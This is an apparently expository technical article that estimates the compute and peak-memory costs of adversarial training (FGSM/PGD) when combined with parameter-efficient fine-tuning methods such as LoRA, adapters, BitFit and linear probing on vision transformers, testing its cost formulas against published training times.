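# Compute and memory costs of adversarial training with parameter-efficient updates

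## Adversarial training and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, resist inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. An attacker can often take a photograph that the network labels correctly and make it give a wrong label by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. At every training step, adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model on them. It is one of the few defences that stronger attacks have not broken, but it takes a lot of computation, because each update of the model requires several extra passes through the network to generate the examples.

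Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) was developed to reduce a different burden, that of retraining a large pretrained network, the backbone, for a new task. Updating all of the backbone's millions or billions of parameters takes a great deal of memory and produces another full-size model to store. PEFT freezes most of the backbone and trains a small set of parameters instead. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined PEFT with adversarial training in *FullLoRA*, hoping to get robust models with less storage and training time.

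### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit, and the outer minimization finds the parameters that give the lowest average loss under such perturbations.

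The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers give ε in units of 1/255 of the full range. At ε = 8, each value may rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Most image experiments use ε = 4 or ε = 8.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

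x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This produces the worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the step, so a single large step can miss the worst case.

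Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD-K means K such steps. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8. If the gradient stays positive, a pixel that starts at 100 moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then keeps it at 108. In the remaining three steps, the pixel can move back if the gradient changes sign.

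One training step with PGD-K runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random perturbation within ε.
2. Run the batch forward through the network, compute the loss, and run backward to get the gradient for every pixel. Move each pixel by α and clip.
3. Repeat the second step until K attack steps are complete. The parameters do not change during this time.
4. Run the attacked batch forward once more, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the trainable parameters, and update them once.

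With K = 7 attack steps, each update takes eight forward and eight backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Estimates of the compute required can therefore start from a factor of eight.

The last step treats the attacked images as fixed data, although they depend on the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks and approximate attacks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

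### What each pass computes and stores

A network with two layers is enough to show where time and memory go. Leaving out bias terms, let

h = W₁x,  a = max(h, 0),  z = W₂a

and let the loss L compare the output z with the correct label. The forward pass computes h, a, z and L in that order. The intermediate results h and a are activations, and the software keeps what it needs of them in memory for the backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss downward:

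- g_z = ∂L/∂z
- gradient for W₂ = g_z aᵀ
- g_a = W₂ᵀ g_z
- g_h = g_a where h > 0, and 0 elsewhere
- gradient for W₁ = g_h xᵀ
- g_x = W₁ᵀ g_h

An attack step needs only g_x, the gradient with respect to the pixels. It can skip both weight gradients, but it has to multiply by W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀ whether or not those matrices are trainable. If W₁ is frozen and only W₂ is trained, the backward pass on ordinary images can stop once it has computed the gradient for W₂. Adversarial training must first run K backward passes all the way to x to construct the attacked images, so the usual savings from fine-tuning do not automatically carry over.

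Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages in memory for each trainable parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each trainable parameter therefore requires storing four numbers (its value, its gradient and the two averages), while a frozen parameter requires storing only its value. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) cites the memory used by these averages, called the optimizer state, as a key motivation for the PEFT method LoRA.

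### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and ε. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

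A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and even PGD can be weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step.

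Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

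AutoAttack has since become the standard test for the public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). It remains a minimum test, and the leaderboard is also open to adaptive attacks, which are each tailored to one defence.

### Where each method puts its trainable parameters

The examples below use ViT-B, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. It cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block.

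**Full fine-tuning** updates every parameter of the backbone and the final classification layer. **Linear probing** trains only the classification layer and uses the frozen backbone to extract features.

**BitFit** trains the classification layer and the bias terms, which are the constants a layer adds after multiplying its input by its weights. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) proposed it for the language model BERT, where the biases make up less than 0.1% of all parameters.

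**Adapters** are small new layers inside the backbone. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) places one adapter after each attention block and another after each feed-forward block. An adapter projects a vector of d numbers down to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to d and adds the result to its own input. Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. The projections start near zero, so at first the adapter passes its input through almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues also train the layer normalization parameters, which rescale the activations.

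**LoRA**, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged backbone. The correction has r(d + k) parameters, which for a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 32 is 32 × 1,536 = 49,152, one twelfth of the 589,824 in the full matrix. Adding BA to W₀ after training lets the model run at its original speed.

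The same formula gives the trainable parameter count reported by Yuan and colleagues, who applied LoRA at rank 32 to the query, key and value matrices of each attention block and to both 768-by-3,072 feed-forward matrices. The count is 3 × 49,152 + 2 × 122,880 = 393,216 per layer, or 4.72 million across 12 layers. This is about 5.5% of the 85.15 million parameters that full fine-tuning updates.

**Visual prompts** are extra trainable tokens added to the image tokens. Despite the name, they contain neither text nor pixels. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) insert them either at the first layer only or as a new set at every layer, and train them together with the classification layer.

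| Method | Location of the trainable parameters | Approximate number in ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Whole network | 86 million |
| Linear probing | Classification layer | 7,690 for ten classes |
| BitFit | Bias terms throughout the backbone | 0.1 million |
| Adapters, m = 64 | New layers after each attention and feed-forward block | 2.4 million |
| LoRA, rank 32 | Alongside five weight matrices in each layer | 4.7 million |
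| Visual prompts, 50 tokens | Input of the first layer, or of every layer | 0.04 or 0.46 million |

The last four counts leave out the classification layer, and the adapter count also leaves out layer normalization.

### Ordinary and adversarially pretrained checkpoints

Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, a saved set of parameters, and results depend heavily on how that checkpoint was trained. An ordinary checkpoint has no robustness, so a PEFT method that starts from one has to produce all of it by training only a few parameters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that an ordinary ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 96.26% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00% against PGD-20 at ε = 8. Adversarial full fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy to 43.60% and lowered the clean accuracy to 85.04%.

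*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) instead starts with backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Linear probing can work with these backbones because their frozen features are already robust. With a Swin-B, another vision transformer, linear probing reached 53.43% robust accuracy on Caltech256, against 50.24% for full fine-tuning (PGD-10, ε = 8). On CIFAR-10, linear probing reached only 35.19%, against 60.08% for full fine-tuning.

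Robust accuracy from one kind of starting point therefore does not predict what the same method achieves from the other. The total compute also differs, because adversarial pretraining requires a large amount of it, which a paper's reported fine-tuning hours do not include.

### What freezing might save

PEFT saves a large amount of memory and time in ordinary training. When Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to the 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3, GPU memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and training time per token fell by about a quarter.

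Adversarial attacks during training can shrink the time saved by freezing most of a model's parameters. Zhao and Bagchi trained their Swin-B on Caltech256 for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Without attacks, full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours and linear probing took 0.71 hours, a saving of 69%. With PGD-7 attacks, the times were 13.50 and 11.98 hours, a saving of only 11%. Wang and colleagues updated only about 5% of the weights in their backbones and found that peak memory fell but training was no faster. Yuan and colleagues, however, report that LoRA cut adversarial training of a ViT-B from 11.17 hours to 8.10.

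## Estimating the compute of one training step

The factor of eight for PGD-7 is too high because an attack step can skip the weight gradients. If the attack is written to skip them, freezing parameters saves gradient computation only in the weight update, so PEFT shortens adversarial training very little.

### Three matrix products in each layer

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying by weight matrices. For a linear layer y = Wa with an N by N matrix W, training on one vector takes the same three products as in the two-layer example, with g_y as the gradient of the loss with respect to y:

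- forward pass: y = Wa
- gradient for the layer's input: g_a = Wᵀ g_y
- gradient for the weights: g_y aᵀ

Each product takes N² multiply-adds, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* shows. A batch contains one vector for each token of each image, and the compute for all three products grows in proportion to the number of vectors.

The three products, summed over all layers, take time F for the forward pass, Bx for carrying gradients down to the input, and Bw for computing the weight gradients. A training step of ordinary full fine-tuning takes F + Bx + Bw, so its backward pass takes about twice as long as its forward pass.

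The research group Epoch AI checked this two-to-one ratio by counting operations with NVIDIA's profiler. It held for every layer except the first, where the ratio was one to one because ordinary training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training does need that gradient, so its first layer also has a two-to-one ratio. The ratio was also close to two to one for deep convolutional networks, so the same calculation applies to them.

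The optimizer's arithmetic is small enough to ignore. By Epoch AI's count, Adam performs about 18 operations per parameter at each update, whatever the batch size. For ViT-B this comes to 1.5 billion operations, compared with about 4.3 trillion for a forward pass over 128 images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 197 tokens each.

Treating F, Bx and Bw as equal is an approximation. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, separated the two halves of the backward pass in order to schedule them independently across GPUs, and they counted the operations in each. Attention is what upsets the balance. It multiplies activations by other activations, which adds work to F, twice as much to Bx and none to Bw. For a transformer layer of width h and a sequence of s tokens, the three costs are in the proportion

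24h + 4s : 24h + 8s : 24h

With ViT-B's width of 768 and 197 tokens, this is 1 : 1.04 : 0.96, so the imbalance is slight.

The measured times of F, Bx and Bw can differ more than their operation counts. When Qi and colleagues timed language models on A100 GPUs, Bx took almost exactly as long as F, but Bw took 50% as long in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 74% as long in one with 28.3 billion. This is probably because F and Bx also include steps such as normalization and softmax, which do little arithmetic but spend time reading and writing memory, while Bw consists almost entirely of matrix products. If Bw takes less time than the other two, freezing weights saves less time than it would if all three took equally long.

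### Why the pixel gradient passes through every frozen layer

Freezing W removes only the third product, g_y aᵀ. An attack still requires the second product, Wᵀg_y, at every layer, as in the two-layer example.

A linear network with three layers of one weight each has the output z = w₃w₂w₁x. If w₂ is frozen, training can skip the derivative with respect to w₂, which is w₃w₁x. The derivative with respect to the input is w₃w₂w₁, which still contains w₂ because a frozen weight affects how strongly a change in x changes the output.

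The same holds for a network with L layers, each of which multiplies by W_l and then applies a nonlinear function. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … W_Lᵀ D_L g

where g is the gradient at the output and each D_l is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the nonlinear function. All the weight matrices appear in the product, whether or not they are trainable. Transformers also have shortcuts around their blocks, but a correct gradient includes the path through each block as well as the path around it.

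The slopes in D_l depend on the image. Each attack step changes the image, so the next step needs a new forward pass before its backward pass. The compute for an attack step is therefore F + Bx, and freezing parameters changes neither term.

Deep-learning software works the same way. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library never runs the backward pass through parts of a network in which nothing requires a gradient. In ordinary linear probing, that includes the entire backbone. An attack marks the image as requiring a gradient, so PyTorch must run the backward pass through every layer. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False* confirms that a user can freeze every parameter and still get valid gradients for the input. According to another thread, *How does requires_grad work?*, freezing a single layer disables its weight gradient, but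 PyTorch still computes its input gradient if an earlier layer needs it.

### The cost formula

One training step consists of K attack steps followed by one update of the parameters:

T = K(F + Bx) + U

U is the cost of the update, and it is the only term that depends on which parameters are trainable:

- Full fine-tuning needs all three products, so U = F + Bx + Bw.
- BitFit, LoRA and adapters have trainable parameters throughout the network. Gradients must travel down to the lowest of them, but the large weight matrices need no gradients of their own, so U is about F + Bx.
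- Linear probing needs a forward pass and a negligible amount of work on the classification layer, so U is about F.

If F, Bx and Bw each take one unit of compute, the totals are 2K + 3, 2K + 2 and 2K + 1. The percentages in the table are savings relative to full fine-tuning.

| Attack steps | Full fine-tuning | Parameters spread through the network | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 3 | 2 (33%) | 1 (67%) |
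| K = 1 | 5 | 4 (20%) | 3 (40%) |
| K = 7 | 17 | 16 (6%) | 15 (12%) |
| K = 10 | 23 | 22 (4%) | 21 (9%) |

Adversarial full fine-tuning with PGD-7 thus takes 17/3, or about 5.7, times as much compute as ordinary full fine-tuning, not eight times as much. Freezing saves the same one or two units in every row, but the percentage saved shrinks with more attack steps because each step adds two units to every method.

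The formula also assumes that all K attack steps use every layer and require the same amount of compute. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes this as the typical case and gives a general formula that sums compute over both steps and layers, which also covers attacks that skip some layers in some steps.

### Added layers, scattered weights and partial backward passes

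The estimate of F + Bx for PEFT updates leaves out the work that some methods add. LoRA and adapters bring new matrices, and every attack step has to run through those too. Let ρ be the number of added parameters divided by the number in the backbone's weight matrices. Each added matrix needs its own three products, so with equal unit costs the total is

2K + 2 + (2K + 3)ρ

In ordinary training, where K = 0, a LoRA step takes 2 + 3ρ units and a full fine-tuning step takes 3, which agrees with Thinking Machines' calculation that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning. In adversarial training, LoRA adds work at each attack step, and this cancels LoRA's compute saving once ρ reaches 1/(2K + 3), or 5.9% for PGD-7. The rank-32 LoRA that Yuan and colleagues used on ViT-B adds 393,216 parameters to the 7,077,888 in each layer's matrices, so ρ is 5.6% and a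 PGD-7 training step takes 16.9 units, compared with 17 for full fine-tuning.

By this count, the LoRA that Yuan and colleagues used should have saved almost no time, but they reported a saving of 27%. Attack code that also computes weight gradients could explain the difference. The work LoRA adds is partly avoidable because the parameters stay fixed during an attack. A program could add BA to W₀ before the first attack step and run the attack at the backbone's original speed.

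Visual prompts have very few parameters but can require even more compute. Fifty prompt tokens lengthen a 197-token sequence by about a quarter, and every layer processes them in every pass. At K = 7, this raises the estimate from 16 units to about 20, which is more than full fine-tuning requires, so the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to compute.

The sparse method of Wang and colleagues also does not save any of Bw. It selects trainable weights individually by the size of their gradients, so they are scattered across each matrix. The backward pass computes the full weight gradient and then discards the entries for frozen weights. U remains F + Bx + Bw, and Wang and colleagues state that the method does not reduce the number of operations. Choosing the weights takes an extra epoch of adversarial training, which adds about 2.5% to their 40-epoch runs.

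Choosing whole columns instead of scattered weights avoids this. The weight gradient is g_y aᵀ, so the gradient for one column is g_y times the matching entry of a. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) discusses one such method, Partial Connection Adaptation. If it trains 16 columns of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, computing their gradients takes 0.4% of the work of computing the full weight gradient.

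Ko also tested making only the upper layers trainable, which lets an ordinary backward pass stop partway down. One epoch of fine-tuning the language model LLaMA2-7B took 6 hours 4 minutes with trainable columns in every layer, 5 hours 16 minutes with them in the top three quarters of the layers (13% less), and 4 hours 19 minutes with them in the top half (29% less). The formula predicts savings of 12.5% and 25%, since U falls from F + Bx to F plus three quarters or one half of Bx. With PGD-7, restricting trainable columns to the top half would save only half a unit out of 16, or about 3%, because the backward pass in each of the seven attack steps must still reach the pixels.

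Side networks, which are small trainable networks that run beside a frozen backbone and read its intermediate features, take the same idea further. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation*, point out that common PEFT methods compute gradients through almost the entire backbone, whereas side-network methods can confine the backward pass to the side network. In adversarial training, this advantage applies only to the update. The gradient for the pixels has to pass through both networks because the side network's inputs come from the backbone, so the cost is at best close to the 2K + 1 of linear probing.

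### Testing the formula on measured times

Zhao and Bagchi published training times for four fine-tuning methods, each with PGD-7 and FGSM, which is enough to test the formula at two values of K. They wanted to find out whether FGSM could replace PGD-7 without much loss of robustness, and it largely could. The times below come from the 40-epoch Swin-B runs on Caltech256 described earlier, with images resized to 224 by 224 pixels and a batch size of 128.

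Zhao and Bagchi published the totals in the first two columns below, but not the figures in the last two, which are calculated from those totals. All times are in minutes and cover the complete run.

| Method | PGD-7 | FGSM | One attack step (calculated) | Update (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 810.3 | 231.4 | 96.5 | 134.9 |
| Adapter | 796.4 | 198.3 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| BitFit | 779.0 | 199.6 | 96.6 | 103.0 |
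| Linear probing | 718.9 | 139.8 | 96.5 | 43.3 |

For full fine-tuning, with A standing for the cost of an attack step, the formula gives two equations:

7A + U = 810.3
A + U = 231.4

Subtracting the second from the first gives 6A = 578.9, so A is 96.5 minutes and U is 134.9 minutes. "One attack step" here means one step for every batch over all 40 epochs. Time spent once per training step, such as loading the images, cancels in the subtraction and is included in U.

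These two equations have two unknowns, so they can be fitted exactly even if the estimates are wrong. A first test is to compare the compute of the attack step across methods, since it should be the same for all of them if freezing parameters has no effect on it. The values for full fine-tuning, BitFit and linear probing agree to within 0.1%.

The runs without an attack were not used in the calculation, so they provide a second test. They should take exactly U. Full fine-tuning took 135.6 minutes, compared with a calculated 134.9, and linear probing took 42.6, compared with 43.3. Both differences are below 2%.

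The times for F, Bx and Bw follow from the table. F is the time for the linear-probing update, about 43 minutes. Bx is the rest of the attack step, about 53 minutes, and Bw is the rest of the full update, about 38 minutes. Their ratio is 1 : 1.23 : 0.89. The same calculation for the ViT-B runs gives 41, 43 and 35 minutes, or 1 : 1.06 : 0.87. Treating the three times as equal is therefore reasonable for these backbones, although Bw is the shortest in both cases.

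Even the equal-cost version predicts the savings from linear probing well. It gives 40% for FGSM and 12% for PGD-7, and the measured savings for Swin-B are 39.6% and 11.3%. The time saved is nearly the same for both attacks, 91.6 and 91.4 minutes, as expected if freezing affects only the update.

BitFit also saves about the same time with both attacks, between 31 and 32 minutes. This is less than the 38 minutes that Bw saves, perhaps because BitFit still has to sum gradients for every bias. Adapters save 33.1 minutes with FGSM but only 13.9 with PGD-7, because their extra layers make each attack step about 3.2 minutes longer. PGD-7 has six more attack steps than FGSM, which add about 19 minutes and account for the whole difference.

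The calculated costs can also be used to forecast training time with other attacks. With PGD-10, the same full fine-tuning run should take 10 × 96.5 + 134.9 = 1,100 minutes, or 18.3 hours. Linear probing should take 16.8 hours.

### Estimating hours for another run

The total time of a run is T multiplied by the number of training steps, so time per image is easier to compare across datasets than total time. Zhao and Bagchi trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, or one million image presentations. The attack step for Swin-B, calculated as before, took 98.7 minutes in total, or 5.9 milliseconds per image. On Oxford Flowers, which has only 2,040 training images, the attack step took 4.0 minutes over 20 epochs, which is also 5.9 milliseconds per image. The times per image match because all images were the same size when they reached the network.

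The compute needed for a forward pass depends on image and patch sizes. Zhao and Bagchi enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, and their ViT-B divided each into 196 patches. Wang and colleagues used the same backbone and dataset but kept the images at 32 by 32 pixels and used patches of 4 by 4, which gives 64 patches per image. Their forward pass therefore needs about a third of the arithmetic. Training hours from the two papers would not be comparable even if they had used the same GPUs.

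Compute can be roughly estimated without measurements, since a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For ViT-B at 197 tokens, this is about 33 billion operations per image, so PGD-7 with full fine-tuning takes 17 times as many, about 570 billion. Zhao and Bagchi's ViT-B run on CIFAR-10 took 717.8 minutes for its million images, which corresponds to 13 trillion operations per second. That rate depends on the GPU, numerical precision and software, and would have to be measured again on a different system.

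Timing a few dozen batches is usually easier than calculating the compute. After the first few batches have warmed up the actual machine, the person planning the run times one attack step and one update on it, then multiplies by the planned number of steps. These timings include any added layers and account for some operations taking longer than others.

Such an estimate still depends on choosing the right number of epochs. Zhao and Bagchi found that Swin-B with adapters needed 40 epochs on Oxford Flowers to reach a good solution at ε = 8, while the other methods used 20. They suspected that the newly added layers needed more data than this small dataset could provide. With PGD-7, the adapter run took 66.6 minutes, compared with 33.9 for full fine-tuning, because doubling the number of steps outweighed the saving of a few percent per step.

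### The attack's share of the compute in other tasks

If the forward pass, activation gradients and weight gradients each take the same compute, a K-step attack accounts for 2K/(2K + 3) of the compute in full fine-tuning, or 82% at K = 7. In the Swin-B runs, the attack took up 83% of the running time with full fine-tuning and 94% with linear probing.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies latent adversarial training, in which the attack perturbs a language model's internal representations instead of its input text. It estimates that eight attack steps take about two thirds of the compute. The formula gives a slightly higher figure of 73%, or 16 units out of 22. The other six units are for full fine-tuning, which needs two updates' worth of work because the training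 objective includes a loss on clean text as well as one on attacked representations. The attack steps take somewhat less compute than the formula gives, because the gradient can stop at the attacked layer.

He and colleagues then froze the model and trained only 0.0118% as many parameters. Removing Bw from both parts of the update saves two units out of 22, or 9%. Their complete method reduced compute by 29.6%, and running the attack on a pruned copy of the model saved about 20% by itself. Training almost no parameters therefore helped less than reducing the attack's compute, which is close to what the formula would suggest.

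The attack can take an even larger share. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports H100 GPU timings for three object detectors that were adversarially trained to remove hidden triggers planted by an attacker. Generating the attacks took between 85% and 99% of the time per batch. At equal unit costs, a share of 85% corresponds to about nine attack steps. Where the share is close to 99%, reducing the update time to zero would shorten training by only about 1%.

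### Why adversarial linear probing cannot reuse features

Ordinary linear probing can also avoid repeated passes through the backbone, an advantage the formula does not show. The frozen backbone produces the same features for an image every time, so a program can run each image through it once, store the resulting vector, and train the classification layer on the stored vectors for any number of epochs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ViT-B's 768 features, the stored vectors occupy about 154 megabytes. Training a classifier on them takes very little time.

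Adversarial training removes this possibility, even though the backbone is still frozen. Let V be the weights of the classification layer, p the predicted probabilities and e the vector that has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient that guides the attack is

∇ₓL = J(x_t)ᵀ Vᵀ (p − e)

where J(x_t) contains the derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel of the current image. V changes at each update, so the most damaging perturbation of the same photograph changes from one epoch to the next. J changes as well, because x_t moves at each attack step. The stored features of the clean photograph supply neither the direction of the attack nor the features of the image that results from it.

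Storing J in advance would not help. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 768 features, J has about 116 million entries, more than ViT-B has parameters, and it is exact only at the image used to compute it. Attacking every image once before training and storing the resulting features would remove the inner maximization that defines adversarial training, because the classifier would learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations that are not updated as it changes.

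Zhao and Bagchi's measurements only partly reflect the loss of this advantage. PGD-7 made linear probing 16.9 times as slow as without attacks, and full fine-tuning 6.0 times as slow. If all units of computation took equal time, the ratios would be 15 and 5.7. The adversarial runs of the two methods took similar amounts of time, so the ratios differ mainly because linear probing without attacks is so fast.

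Ordinary linear probing could have been much faster still. Its 42.6 minutes match the time needed for a forward pass through the backbone in each of the 40 epochs, so the runs evidently did not reuse stored features. Training code often applies random crops or flips, which change the image each time and rule out simple reuse. Without such changes, a single pass over the images would have taken about 1.1 minutes, and training the classifier on the stored features would have added almost no time. Adversarial linear probing takes more than 600 times as long as this faster version.

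## Estimating peak memory

Freezing parameters shortens adversarial training very little, but it can lower peak memory, the most GPU memory in use at any moment of a run. It removes most of the parameter gradients and optimizer state, and this saving remains when attacks are added. It saves less on activations, because each attack step must store those needed to backpropagate to the input pixels. In small vision models, activations take up most of the memory, so PEFT often lowers the peak by less than one would expect from the number of trainable parameters.

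### Weights, gradients and optimizer state

Training memory holds the weights, the gradients of the trainable weights, the optimizer state and the activations. Only the size of the activations depends on the batch. The other three make up the parameter side, which is easy to calculate in advance.

A number in the usual 32-bit format takes four bytes. With Adam, a trainable parameter therefore takes 16 bytes (its value, its gradient and two running averages), and a frozen one takes 4. For a ViT-B with 85.2 million parameters and the rank-32 LoRA with 4.7 million, this gives:

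- full fine-tuning: 85.2 million × 16 bytes = 1.27 GiB
- LoRA: 85.2 million × 4 bytes + 4.7 million × 16 bytes = 0.39 GiB

One GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum stores only one running average per trainable parameter, which lowers the two totals to 0.95 and 0.37 GiB.

Wang and colleagues extended this calculation to larger backbones for their sparse method, SAFT, which updates 3.6% of the weights in ViT-B. SAFT's backward pass computes the full weight gradient before discarding most of it, so their estimate includes gradients for all the weights. The LoRA column below comes from a separate calculation that assumes the same share of added parameters as in ViT-B, 5.5%. All figures are in GiB, for Adam with 32-bit numbers.

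| Backbone | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | SAFT | LoRA (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.2 million | 1.27 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 4.53 | 2.35 | 1.38 |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 9.42 | 4.88 | 2.88 |
| InternViT-6B | 5.9 billion | 87.92 | 45.56 | 26.85 |

The estimates in both PEFT columns are on the high side, because a program that discards each layer's unneeded gradients immediately would never hold a complete set, and a LoRA of fixed rank adds a smaller share of parameters to a wider backbone. Before storing any activations, full fine-tuning of InternViT-6B, the largest model, needs 88 GiB, which is too much for a single 80 GB GPU, while LoRA leaves about two thirds of that GPU free.

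### Which activations each layer has to keep

In *LST*, Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) worked out the most activation memory that freezing can save. Suppose a layer with input a computes z = Wa + b and then applies a nonlinear function σ, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. As in the two-layer example, the gradient is g aᵀ for W and Wᵀ g for the layer's input. The gradient for b is g. The software computes g by multiplying the gradient from the layer above by the slope σ′(z).

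The input a appears only in the gradient for W, so if W is frozen the software can discard a during the forward pass. It still has to keep the slopes, or the values of z that determine them, to pass any gradient further down. These are usually the same size as the inputs, so freezing every weight matrix saves at most half of the activation memory. BitFit can save this memory too, because the gradient for b does not involve a.

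*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the normalization and attention operations in a transformer layer must keep their activations even when the weights are frozen. Attention, for example, multiplies queries, keys and values by one another, so the gradient for each depends on the others.

The count below applies this to one layer of ViT-B, for images represented by 64 patch tokens and one classification token. The unit is one vector of 768 numbers per token.

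| Activation | Trainable matrices | Frozen matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the two normalization layers | 2 | 2 |
| Shared input of the query, key and value matrices | 1 | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 | 3 |
| Attention weights | 1 | 1 |
| Input of the attention output matrix | 1 | 0 |
| Input of the first feed-forward matrix | 1 | 0 |
| Input of the nonlinear function | 4 | 4 |
| Input of the second feed-forward matrix | 4 | 0 |
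| Total | 17 | 10 |

Freezing all the matrices saves 7 units out of 17, or 41%. The exact count depends on the software and the sequence length. For instance, the attention weights take more than one unit with longer token sequences, unless the program recomputes them instead of storing them.

LoRA loses part of this saving. It adds BAx to a frozen matrix's output, where x is the matrix's input, and the gradient for A is Bᵀg xᵀ. The software therefore has to store x again for every matrix that LoRA adapts. Yuan and colleagues adapted the query, key and value matrices and both feed-forward matrices. Storing the inputs to these matrices adds back six of the seven units, and storing the short vectors Ax adds about 0.2, for a total of 16.2. Adapting only the query, key and value matrices would bring the total to about 11.

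The choice of which matrices to adapt thus affects memory much more than the rank does. Adapting the second feed-forward matrix takes four units of memory, because its input is four times as wide as the others.

Measurements from ordinary training fit this account. Sung and colleagues measured 17.6 GB for full fine-tuning of the language model T5-base, 13.0 GB for adapters (26% less), 12.6 GB for LoRA (28% less) and 10.7 GB for BitFit (39% less). Adapters and LoRA fell well short of the theoretical saving of half, and BitFit came closer. Prompt tuning trained the fewest parameters but used the most memory, 22.2 GB, because the added prompts lengthen the sequence in every layer.

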